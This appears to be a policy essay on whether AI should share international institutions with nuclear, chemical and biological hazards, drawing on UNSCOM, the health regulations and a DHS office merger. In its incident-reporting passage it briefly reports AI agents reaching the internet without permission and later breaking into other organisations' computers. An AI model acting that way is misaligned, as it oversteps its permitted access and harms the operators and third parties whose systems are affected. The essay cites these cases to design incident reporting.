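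In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with these agents. In 1996 UNSCOM destroyed Al Hakam, a factory that Iraq had claimed made animal feed.

Inspectors cannot usefully measure stocks of bacteria, but they can weigh tonnes of growth medium as easily as they can weigh uranium. Tracking growth medium worked in Iraq partly because the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had extraordinary rights. It could go anywhere, interview scientists, copy documents and ask other governments what their companies had sold. No party to the Biological Weapons Convention has accepted anything similar.

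### How the teams worked together

UNSCOM missions usually had a main subject, such as missiles or chemical weapons. The teams combined weapons specialists from several countries with interpreters, document analysts, medical staff and explosives experts. This let chemists and missile engineers examine the same evidence, though each remained a specialist in their own field.

Having one body inspect several kinds of weapon helped with Iraq's missile warheads. Missile inspectors wanted to know how many Iraq had destroyed, while chemists and biologists wanted to know what had been in them. Without the missile inspectors' work, the chemists would have had a much harder time finding warhead fragments to test. In 1998 an American laboratory reported traces of the nerve agent VX on some fragments, though Iraq said it had never put VX in a weapon. French and Swiss laboratories did not clearly confirm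 the result, and the matter stayed in dispute.

Covering these hazards together made sense because one government had run all the programmes and used some of the same people and methods to hide them. A document seized by one team could show another where to inspect next. AI developers are not usually part of a state's biological or nuclear weapons programme, so inspectors of all three would rarely find useful evidence in the same place.

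An exception would be a state that secretly used AI to design weapons. Inspectors might then want an AI specialist on the team to recover models and chat records from seized computers, much as UNSCOM used document analysts.

### How intelligence links damaged UNSCOM

UNSCOM had few sources of its own, so it relied on governments for satellite pictures, defectors' reports and equipment. Governments also lent and paid for most of its staff, some of whom came from intelligence services. This help was useful because Iraq was hiding things. UNSCOM began intercepting the radio messages of Iraqi security forces to find out where they were hidden.

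In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations and equipment to spy on Iraq for its own purposes. UNSCOM's leaders denied agreeing to this. But Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports gave other governments grounds to believe it.

By then UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq. They withdrew in December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and Saddam Hussein's government refused to let them return. The bombing and the long dispute over access would probably have ended UNSCOM's work on their own, but the spying reports made it much harder to defend bringing it back.

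In December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees paid from a share of Iraq's oil income, so it did not need governments to lend it staff. It still accepted intelligence from governments, but Blix insisted that they should get none in return.

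UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. It had separate chemical, biological and missile teams, and another that combined the three. The inspectors found a few empty chemical warheads and showed that one type of missile could fly farther than allowed. They were still overseeing the destruction of those missiles when they left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

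American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. So the two inspectorates and the IAEA had a better record than many governments believed at the time. But they could not prove that nothing remained, because Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and kept poor records of the destruction.

Spying would be a worse problem for an AI inspectorate, because equipment that monitors a data centre's network traffic could also collect its users' private messages. UNMOVIC's rules on pay and one-way intelligence would be worth copying, but it would still be hard to find AI specialists with no ties to the companies or governments involved.

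### Why UNMOVIC did not become permanent

After the invasion, UNMOVIC still had trained inspectors from dozens of countries but had no inspections left to do. Several people proposed that the UN keep the inspectors. In 2006 an international commission led by Blix recommended a small technical unit under the Security Council, with a list of trained inspectors it could call up when needed. Supporters had a good argument, because no other international body inspected biological or missile programmes.

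The Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007 instead. Fourteen members voted for this and Russia abstained, complaining that nobody had formally certified Iraq's disarmament. Several things worked against a permanent body:

- The United States had taken over the search in Iraq and wanted UNMOVIC to end.
- UNMOVIC lived on Iraqi money, and Iraq's new government wanted to stop paying. No other member offered to replace it.
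- The IAEA and the OPCW already covered nuclear and chemical weapons, so the new body would have duplicated some of their work.
- Many states did not want a standing inspectorate under a Council whose five permanent members could veto any inspection of themselves.

The last point would matter most for AI. The UN Security Council could impose UNSCOM on Iraq because Iraq had lost a war and had no veto. The leading AI developers are mainly in the United States and China, and each country could veto an inspection of its own companies. An inspectorate created in this way could still examine data centres in smaller countries, where inspections are least needed.

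Some of the skills survived in a looser arrangement, under which the UN Secretary-General can send experts from a list to investigate a suspected chemical or biological attack. In 2013 Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist who had worked for UNSCOM, led such a team in Syria, with specialists from the OPCW and the WHO. The team confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin near Damascus, but had no mandate to identify them. The UN had assembled a mixed team for one case without having a permanent organisation to handle all such cases.

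### A duty to report that covers any cause

Before 2005 the International Health Regulations applied only to cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2003 SARS, a new lung disease not on that list, spread to more than two dozen countries. WHO members rewrote the rules in 2005, and the new version took effect in 2007. It defines a disease as any illness or medical condition that could seriously harm people, whatever its origin or source, so it also covers illness caused by poisoning or radiation.

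When something unusual happens, a government asks four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox, must always be reported. The basic capacities that each country must maintain also cover chemical and radiation emergencies.

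It makes sense for these hazards to share a warning system, because doctors see symptoms before they know the cause. In October 2007 people in Cacuaco, a town in Angola, began arriving at hospital drowsy and unable to walk properly. Doctors could not tell at first whether the cause was an infection. The WHO sent specialists, and laboratory tests found bromide, an industrial chemical that people had eaten in place of table salt. More than 400 people fell ill. A system that covered only infections might have dropped the case once those tests came back negative.

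Cases like this are the exception. By the end of 2024 the WHO had declared eight international health emergencies, all of them outbreaks of infectious disease. It did not declare one after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when the IAEA was the main international source of information about the reactors. In yearly self-assessments, governments have usually rated chemical and radiation emergencies among their weaker areas. So the wide definition has occasionally been useful, but most money and attention still go to infections.

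The duty is also hard to enforce. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and Chinese officials sent information on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline for a first reply. The WHO cannot fine a government or send in inspectors without that government's consent.

The regulations would already cover a virus designed with AI once it made people ill, but not the Hugging Face attack, because it made nobody ill. The four questions could still be a model for AI incidents if someone replaced the medical ones. For example, a developer might have to report an event if any two of these were true: it caused serious harm, the AI system did something unexpected, other organisations' systems were at risk, and others needed to act to protect themselves.

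In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. This was unexpected and arguably put other organisations at risk, so the reporting criteria would have required a report about six weeks before the attack. But someone has to apply those criteria, and the staff on call in June did not think the behaviour was serious enough to stop the test.

### What the three arrangements have in common

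None of the three replaced the specialist bodies, and each joined the hazards for a limited purpose.

| | What it joined | What stayed apart | What AI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | National laws and reporting on three kinds of weapon | Treaties, inspections, the IAEA and the OPCW | No agreed list of dangerous models; lawful companies make them |
| UNSCOM and UNMOVIC | Inspection of chemical, biological and missile programmes in one country | Nuclear inspection, though UNSCOM helped | Leading developers are in states with a veto |
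| International Health Regulations | Warning of any event that could make people ill | Technical work on reactors and weapons | AI incidents often have no medical symptoms |

The hazards each one covered also had something concrete in common. Resolution 1540 targets the same smugglers and terrorists whatever weapon they want, UNSCOM dealt with one government, and the health regulations start with cases of illness. AI and biological weapons involve the same people when a terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, and the same illness when an AI-designed virus causes an outbreak. Neither link exists when AI agents break into a company's computers.

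Of the three precedents, those that covered more countries had weaker powers. UNSCOM could enter almost any building, but only in Iraq. Resolution 1540 and the health regulations apply nearly everywhere, but neither gives anyone a right to inspect. To do much more than these did, a single institution for AI and the other hazards would need both worldwide reach and strong inspection powers, and none of the precedents shows how to get states to accept both.

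The two worldwide arrangements also define their subjects differently. Resolution 1540 uses lists of materials, while the health regulations describe effects. Lists of AI models would soon be out of date, so a rule based on effects would probably last longer. Such a rule suits a duty to report an incident, because the person reporting has already seen what happened. It suits a criminal ban much less well, because a developer needs to know before training a model whether it will be illegal.

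## What could go wrong in a consolidated institution

No institution has yet combined AI with the other hazards, so critics have to infer the likely faults of such an institution from narrower bodies. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) did this for AI by looking at how countries have handled trade, the environment and security. They considered whether AI should have one central body, but not whether that body should also cover other hazards.

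A central body should cost less, because countries would not have to pay for several secretariats or send diplomats to several sets of meetings. Poorer countries could take part more fully. A central body would also have more political weight. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of breaking its rules.

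Central bodies are slow to create and hard to change. Nineteen countries took 8 months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Strict rules also tend to keep countries out. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later withdrew anyway.

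Cihon and colleagues were undecided about forum shopping, in which countries take an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them what they want. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also got a treaty after leaving a stalled forum. A central body would make both moves harder.

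An earlier version of *Fragmentation and the Future* concluded that a well-designed body covering "a set of coherent issues" could be beneficial, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". The journal version keeps both conclusions. The evidence comes from selected examples, so it shows what can happen better than how often. The WTO had American support from the start, which may explain its power better than its structure does.

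Adding nuclear, chemical and biological hazards to an AI institution would save mostly on administration, since each hazard would still need its own specialists. An AI-only body would have almost nothing to replace, but a joint one would have to take over work from the IAEA and the OPCW, which have decades of experience and their own treaties. Its issues would also have much less in common than those of an AI-only body. The main gain would be political leverage, because a country that wanted help with reactors or vaccines would have more reason to follow the AI rules. But that link also means a dispute over AI could interrupt the help with reactors.

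### How a dispute over one hazard could block the others

Suppose each of four hazards independently has a 30% chance in a given year of causing a dispute bad enough to block all decisions about it. With four separate bodies, decisions would be blocked on an average of 1.2 hazards a year. If one assembly had to adopt a common agenda by consensus, a single dispute could block decisions on all four. The chance of at least one dispute is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, so decisions would be blocked on an average of about three hazards a year.

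One country can easily stop a meeting that works by consensus, as the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons show. These weapons would select and attack targets without human control. Countries discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. In October, 163 states had voted in the UN General Assembly to negotiate rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine that abstained.

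The treaty's review conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia objected to the role of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, in the debate. It wanted them to speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported this, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports. The conference could not adopt an agenda and stopped before noon, and its president was still looking for a solution six hours later, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

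The parties reached only a weak agreement on 21 November. They will spend two more years working on a possible accord, with no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book. The United States had wanted non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to write.

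Russia's objection took up conference time, but it probably did not determine the result, since the United States and Russia both opposed binding rules. Cihon and colleagues warn that reformers may blame an institution's structure for problems caused by conflict between powerful states.

The case is still relevant to a joint institution because the 1980 treaty also covers several kinds of weapon. It has separate protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and countries have some choice about which to accept. But the protocols share a review conference, so a dispute about who may speak delayed the review of all of them. However, Russia has raised much the same objection at meetings on the BWC, which is a separate treaty. A determined state can still obstruct separate institutions, though it has to do so one at a time.

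Supporters of a joint institution could answer that it need not work by consensus. The OPCW's members can vote, and in 2018 they decided 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to have its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. A joint institution could also let each division set its own agenda. This would prevent the simplest kind of deadlock but would not make the outvoted states comply. The five states that voted against negotiations in October include the country with most of the leading AI developers.

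### The American office that merged nuclear and biological work

A joint institution could move money and staff from other hazards to the one with the most political attention. The closest test is the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which the US Department of Homeland Security formed by merging its nuclear detection office with its health office.

The department proposed a merger in 2015, mainly so that other agencies would know where to take questions about these weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the plan in *Homeland Security* (2016) and found that the department had not compared the costs and benefits, had not fully considered what problems a merger might cause, and had consulted few outsiders. GAO asked for this analysis, but the department refused, calling it duplicative and potentially disruptive.

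The Department of Homeland Security created its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office in December 2017 under James McDonnell, who had been running the nuclear detection office (Crews 2017, *DHS Forms Office to Coordinate Efforts Against Weapons of Mass Destruction*). A year later Congress authorized it for five years. The new office merged two offices of unequal size. In their last separate budget request, the department had asked for about $330 million for nuclear detection and $111 million for the health office, which also handled chemical threats.

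GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) reports that some employees of the merged office could not see how its nuclear and health missions fitted together. The nuclear staff had worked mostly with physicists and police to detect and prevent attacks, while the health staff had worked with public health officials to prepare for and respond to them. Former health staff said they felt largely subsumed under the nuclear office's leaders and could not pass on their own best practices. The merged office also had three heads with different ideas of what it was for.

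In 2019 the office came last in a ranking of workplaces across the federal government. It scored 37.6 out of 100 for staff engagement, almost 20 points below the next-lowest part of the department. Morale then improved. The share of staff who said they knew how their work related to the office's goals rose from 45% in 2019 to 75% in 2020, although a smaller share of staff answered the 2020 survey.

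Low morale does not prove that the work suffered. GAO's findings on the work itself are mixed:

| Work | After the merger |
|---|---|
| Helping cities detect radiation | Grew from 5 areas to 13 |
| Finding gaps in nuclear detection | Stopped |
| New radiation monitors for busy ports | Delayed from 2018–2020 to 2023–2024 |
| Air sampling for biological attacks | Continued in more than 30 areas |
| Collecting reports on disease threats | Continued, with more than 635 reports in fiscal year 2021 |
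| Contact with cities that had tested chemical defences | Lapsed in 2018, according to the cities' officials |

The merger can't explain all of the bad results. The port monitors were late partly because of technical faults, a contract dispute and a government shutdown. Around the time of the merger, the department also cancelled dozens of exercises and lost many of its scientists and policy specialists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration has gutted programs aimed at detecting weapons of mass destruction* (2019). Both were partly due to the administration's choices about what to cut.

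The nuclear side had about three-quarters of the merged office's money and supplied its first head, but managers still dropped the nuclear gap analysis because they thought the earlier analyses were good enough. The Defense Department and the border agency disagreed, since no one else in the government did this work. The acting head later told Defense Daily that he was bringing the analysis back (*After Lapse, DHS Office Renewing Focus On Nuke Detection Architecture*). A merged office may therefore neglect any specialist task whose value its managers don't recognise, even when it belongs to the larger partner.

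The office followed some of GAO's advice about mergers by setting up a leadership team and at least 17 working groups in which employees could comment on the changes. Despite this consultation, GAO still found low morale and doubts about the programmes in 2021.

The merger then broke down in stages. In 2022 the department set up a separate Office of Health Security, which it said would address concerns about the merged office, according to FEDagent's *DHS Launches New Health Security Office*. The five-year law expired in December 2023 after Senator Rand Paul held up its renewal. The office continued to operate, but about two dozen people, roughly a tenth of the staff, left within six months, according to Federal News Network's *How one DHS office is trying to bounce back*.

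The Trump administration proposed dismantling the office in its May 2025 budget request, and Congress agreed in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). A table in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* divides about $375 million among seven parts of the department. More than half goes to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which responds to disasters. The port monitors go to the border agency that uses them. One senior official now coordinates the work, and the department had 90 days to tell Congress how it would prevent any loss of capability.

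Coyle thinks some of these transfers make sense but expects a coordinator to have much less influence than the assistant secretary who ran the office (*DHS CWMD Office to Close*, 2026). Mary Ellen Callahan, who held that post from 2023 to 2025, argued in *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* (The Hill) that no other federal office was better equipped to prevent an attack such as drones spraying a chemical over a stadium. Both may be right, and it is too early to know whether the dispersed programmes work better.

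The closure is also weak evidence that mergers fail, because the administration was cutting many federal offices. The years before it are more informative. The State Department had similar trouble when it merged three arms control and nonproliferation bureaus into two after the September 2001 attacks. GAO found that that merger did not achieve all its goals either, according to Federal News Network's *GAO says State Department merger is lacking* (2009).

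An international merger would probably be harder, since the two American offices already shared a government, laws and a budget process. If states founded a joint institution now, AI would probably get most of the attention, and the BWC's four-person support unit would be easy to overlook. Fixed budgets would protect each division's money, but the director could still spend nearly all their time on AI.

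### Slow rules for a fast technology

Several weapons treaties rely partly on lists, which can take a long time to change. Russian scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and one of the developers discussed them publicly in the 1990s. The parties to the CWC added them to the treaty's lists only in November 2019, more than a year after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England. The delay did less harm than it might have because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, and the lists mainly determine what companies must declare and what inspectors routinely check.

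A rule based on computing power would have no such general ban behind it. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the earlier example, a threshold set at the start of a 91-month negotiation would be more than 2,500 times too high by the end. AI also meets two conditions that, according to Cihon and colleagues, each tend to prolong negotiations on new technologies: a few countries have far more at stake than others, and companies know much more than governments.

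They also suggest remedies, such as rules that state a principle instead of a number, regular renegotiation, and "sunset clauses" that make a rule expire unless members renew it. Sunset clauses are risky because members who want to end a rule only have to block its renewal. Congress put an expiry date in the American office's founding law, and one senator's objections were then enough to let the law lapse.

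It seems safer to let officials update the AI rules. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold without a new law, although member governments and the European Parliament can object. A joint institution could give its AI division a similar power. The nuclear division would not need it, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not change every few months, and states might not want officials to revise nuclear rules so quickly. The divisions would therefore need different procedures and would have less to share.

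### One failure in every field

Cihon and colleagues point out that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. This protection is weaker when each body handles a different hazard than when several work on the same one, because a chemical weapons body such as the OPCW could not take over the work of a failed AI agency.

Suppose any institution has a 10% chance of failing in a given decade. If four separate institutions each covered one hazard and failed independently, all four would fail in the same decade only once in 10,000 decades. A single institution covering all four hazards would fail in one decade out of ten. In both cases, an average of 0.4 hazards per decade would be left without a working institution. The argument for separation therefore depends on losing all four at once being worse than losing the same number at different times. It probably is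 worse, because working institutions can lend staff to ones that have failed. In 2013, the UN could send inspectors to Syria quickly because the OPCW and the WHO had specialists to lend.

A loss of trust could spread in the same way. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the WHO during the 2009 flu pandemic. Critics complained that drug companies had paid some of the experts who advised the WHO on flu drugs. An outside review in 2011 found no wrongdoing but criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. If the WHO had also regulated AI, the suspicion could have reduced trust in its AI decisions too, much as the reports of spying discredited UNSCOM's work on every weapon it covered.

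It is less clear whether a single institution would be easier to capture. Lobbying one set of officials would cost a company less than lobbying several. But a large company can afford to send people to every forum, and a small country or campaign group often can't, so a single forum might also help the weaker side. Separate auditors for each division would help catch errors, provided the director did not appoint all of them.

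### Power over several technologies

In April 2002 the United States persuaded the OPCW's members to dismiss its first director-general, José Bustani of Brazil. The United States accused him of mismanagement, but Bustani said it objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the CWC, which would have meant inspections there. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but he had already been replaced.

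In a joint institution, the same vote would have replaced the person in charge of nuclear, biological and AI inspections as well. A country that influenced the director could affect which laboratories inspectors visited, which AI models they judged safe and which accusations reached the Security Council. The institution's files would also describe weak points in several of its members' most important technologies.

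States have refused to concentrate this much power before. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it expected the United States and its allies to control the authority. China might see an AI authority dominated by American specialists in much the same way.

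Most international bodies have too little power to be dangerous. The IAEA is short of money, and neither it nor the OPCW has an army. An inspectorate that only reports its findings can mislead governments but has no power to make them act.

The danger is greater if the institution can also license training runs or holds copies of the most capable models. To stop a reckless developer in a powerful country, it would need authority that a government or an ambitious director could misuse. This risk would be smaller if one body inspected, another decided on penalties, and a court heard appeals from both. Bustani was able to appeal to a tribunal, but its ruling came too late to restore him to his post. The founders could also choose directors by different votes for different hazards, but the result would closely resemble separate institutions.

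### What separate institutions cost

Separate institutions can also do serious harm. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are safe for the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. One environmental treaty was therefore worsening the problem that another was meant to address. The parties took nearly three decades to agree to phase down HFCs. Scientists and diplomats had known about the conflict for much of that time, so exchanging more information would not have been enough. Cihon and colleagues use this case to show what can happen when no central authority is responsible for settling conflicts between treaties.

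Separate institutions also create duplicate work for governments. In the last two months of 2026, a small country's diplomats in Geneva have had to follow the WHO's pathogen talks, the conference on autonomous weapons and two meetings on biological weapons. Each institution that takes up AI must compete for the same scarce machine-learning specialists, and most cannot pay what AI companies pay.

Fragmentation can be just as bad inside one government. In 2018 GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had not fully integrated and coordinated its chemical defence programmes, and GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) repeats the finding. So the department had a real problem to solve when it merged its offices. The merged office led work on a chemical defence strategy that involved 16 parts of the department, which is some evidence that a central office can bring others together.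 At the same time, it was losing touch with the cities in its old pilot project.

For AI, the larger problem may be subjects that nobody covers. The UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue deal only with civilian AI, and the autonomous-weapons talks deal only with weapons. None of these covers a company's AI agents breaking into another company's computers. A joint institution could be made responsible for such cases, and a government would then at least know where to report one.

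Cihon and colleagues recommended monitoring the existing bodies before replacing them, to see whether their rules conflict, whether they help one another, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. An existing organisation, such as the OECD's AI observatory, could do this regularly at little cost. The monitoring would help to distinguish gaps that persist because no one is responsible for them from gaps that powerful states want to keep. A joint institution might close the first kind, but the second could persist. The United States and Russia have blocked binding rules on autonomous weapons for years, and they could do the same inside a larger institution.

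## Designs between full merger and separate bodies

Most proposals stop well short of a merger. They would keep the IAEA, the OPCW and the WHO, and add something beside or above them. Six designs cover most of the range between a single institution and fully separate ones.

| Design | Functions it joins | How closely |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental panel on catastrophic risks | Assessing | Shared service for all hazards |
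| Coordinating council | Planning and responding | Coordination |
| Joint AI-biology unit | Assessing, and warning others | Shared service for two hazards |
| Umbrella body | Administration and emergency response, with the rest in separate divisions | Umbrella body |
| Separate AI agency with agreements | Exchange of test results and incident reports | Coordination |
| Regime complex left to organise itself | Whatever the existing bodies choose | Coordination at most, often nothing |

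### How each design would work

The panel would copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose volunteer scientists review published research for governments. One group could write about particular hazards, such as nuclear war or AI, and another about problems the hazards share, such as how to forecast events that have never happened. In one version, governments' delegates would have to approve each line of a report's summary by a 90% majority. If all 193 UN members voted, it would take 20 of them to remove a sentence, so no single country could stall the panel as some have stalled the biological and nuclear treaties.

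A panel like this would be cheap but slow. Writing a first draft would take about a year, and review by experts and governments would take several months more. The panel could compare hazards, which the UN's separate panels on AI and nuclear war are not set up to do. But because it would rely mostly on published work, it would see few of the test results that AI companies keep private.

A coordinating council would bring together the heads of existing bodies. For nuclear emergencies, the IAEA already runs the secretariat of a similar inter-agency committee, whose members, including the WHO, have a joint plan for what each will do after an accident. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" that a secretary-general could convene for crises of any origin and later dissolve.

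*A system under stress*, by Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape of the Global Challenges Foundation, calls for bridges between institutions that treat connected risks as separate. It also mentions that countries begin a coordinated response to an asteroid once its chance of hitting the Earth passes 1%. The estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that level in January 2025, and the international warning network issued an alert. A month later, new observations had almost ruled out an impact. A council could use similar triggers, but nobody can yet put a comparable number on the danger from an AI model.

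A joint AI-biology unit would serve the WHO and the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Its staff would measure how much AI models help with dangerous biology, or check national institutes' measurements, and would warn health agencies and DNA suppliers. The WHO would probably have to host the unit, since the BWC's support staff has only four posts. The BWC's parties decide by consensus, so one government could block their participation, but the WHO and the UN's disarmament office could start without them under a written agreement. The unit would not cover nuclear weapons or AI agents that break into computers.

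An umbrella body would need a founding treaty. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* describes a suitable form, though only for AI, in which a convention sets common goals and procedures and separate protocols deal with the most urgent subjects. If the founders extended this to other hazards, each protocol could have its own division, and the divisions could share a director, secure computers and an incident desk. But the IAEA and the OPCW would have to become divisions or stay outside, and if they stayed outside, the body would cover little more than AI and biology.

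States could instead create a separate AI agency and link it to the others by agreements. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes that developers report any training run larger than all previous ones, which then meant more than 10²⁶ FLOP. National AI institutes would do most of the testing, including tests for biological dangers. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?* suggests that the international part could be fairly narrow. It finds clear advantages to international work in five areas, including model evaluations and incident monitoring, but lower or mixed benefits in others, such as data privacy. Evaluations and incident reports are also what biosecurity specialists most need from AI specialists, so an agreement between the two sides could be short.

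The WHO and the IAEA have had an agreement of this kind since 1959. Each must consult the other before starting work in which the other has a substantial interest, and each may hold back confidential information. Critics have long claimed that the agreement lets the IAEA suppress WHO research on radiation, but the WHO denies this. An AI agency could avoid some of this suspicion by publishing exact terms, including a deadline for passing on each kind of warning.

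Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect a regime complex in any case. If governments leave it to organise itself, agencies will form links when they see a need. Governments could still make this easier by agreeing on common terms. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that the UN's yearly AI meeting work towards a shared evaluation framework, with common risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. A self-organised complex would not require any country to give up authority to a new body, but no one would have a duty to fill gaps in it.

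### What governments have proposed

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Governments have since put forward several plans, none of which would place AI in one institution with biological or nuclear hazards.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September with 22 signatories, comes closest to proposing a new agency. It calls for companies to run mandatory tests before they deploy a model, and for governments to adopt common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls for UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are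 crossed".

The text does not mention biological or nuclear weapons, or the bodies that deal with them. But it asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms, which leaves room for an agreement with the WHO or the IAEA. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. Like Accascina, he used the IAEA as a model for an AI body.

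Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, and that the Call neither sets thresholds nor creates an agency. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, objects in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws and punish offenders with prison or very large fines. He is probably right about how long an agreement would take, but enforcing those laws would not by itself get a company's biological test results to the WHO.

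The Paris Call for AI Security comes closest to joining AI and biology, though only in testing. Nine heads of state or government, including those of France and Britain, signed it on 9 November with nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta and xAI were not among the first signatories. The text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to dangerous misuse, including in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. The signatories would publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.

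The Paris Call names an international network for AI measurement as a partner in this work, but not the WHO, the IAEA or the BWC. Its passage on incident reports mentions cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, so a biological warning would have to count as one of the "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The signatories agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help and what it might cover, so they could still add a link to biology.

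CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Paris Call lacks a means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). That seems fair, since the text contains no penalties and no deadlines for reports. Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If large economies imposed that condition, companies would have a stronger reason to take their promises seriously.

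Macron spoke by video to an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. At the summit, Guterres asked countries to develop "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include common testing approaches, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres also wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

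One design would coordinate national AI regulators. UN Secretary-General Guterres wants common terms and assessments that countries can compare, but not one model for every country, according to WAM (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework is not a treaty or regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Gill also said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six, so many governments could do little with a warning.

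The elements Guterres listed do not include a link to biological or nuclear bodies, and the summit left out military AI. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports no firm financial pledges behind the closing call and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade countries to agree on the framework.

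UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament institute, brings AI and nuclear weapons together only in research and discussion. In the summer of 2026 it set up a centre on AI, peace and security with money from all five recognised nuclear powers, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The centre deals mainly with military AI. Robin Geiss, who heads UNIDIR, warned that people have less and less room for judgement, "including in the nuclear domain". UNIDIR is also starting work on the misuse of AI by armed groups. Since it already studies how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, it could become a shared research service for the AI, nuclear and biological fields, though it has no power to inspect anyone.

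In September, the United States and China announced a direct channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Associated Press says the proposed alerts would cover issues that could threaten national security. A leaked model with dangerous biological capabilities might qualify, but the WHO would hear of it only if one of the two governments passed the alert on.

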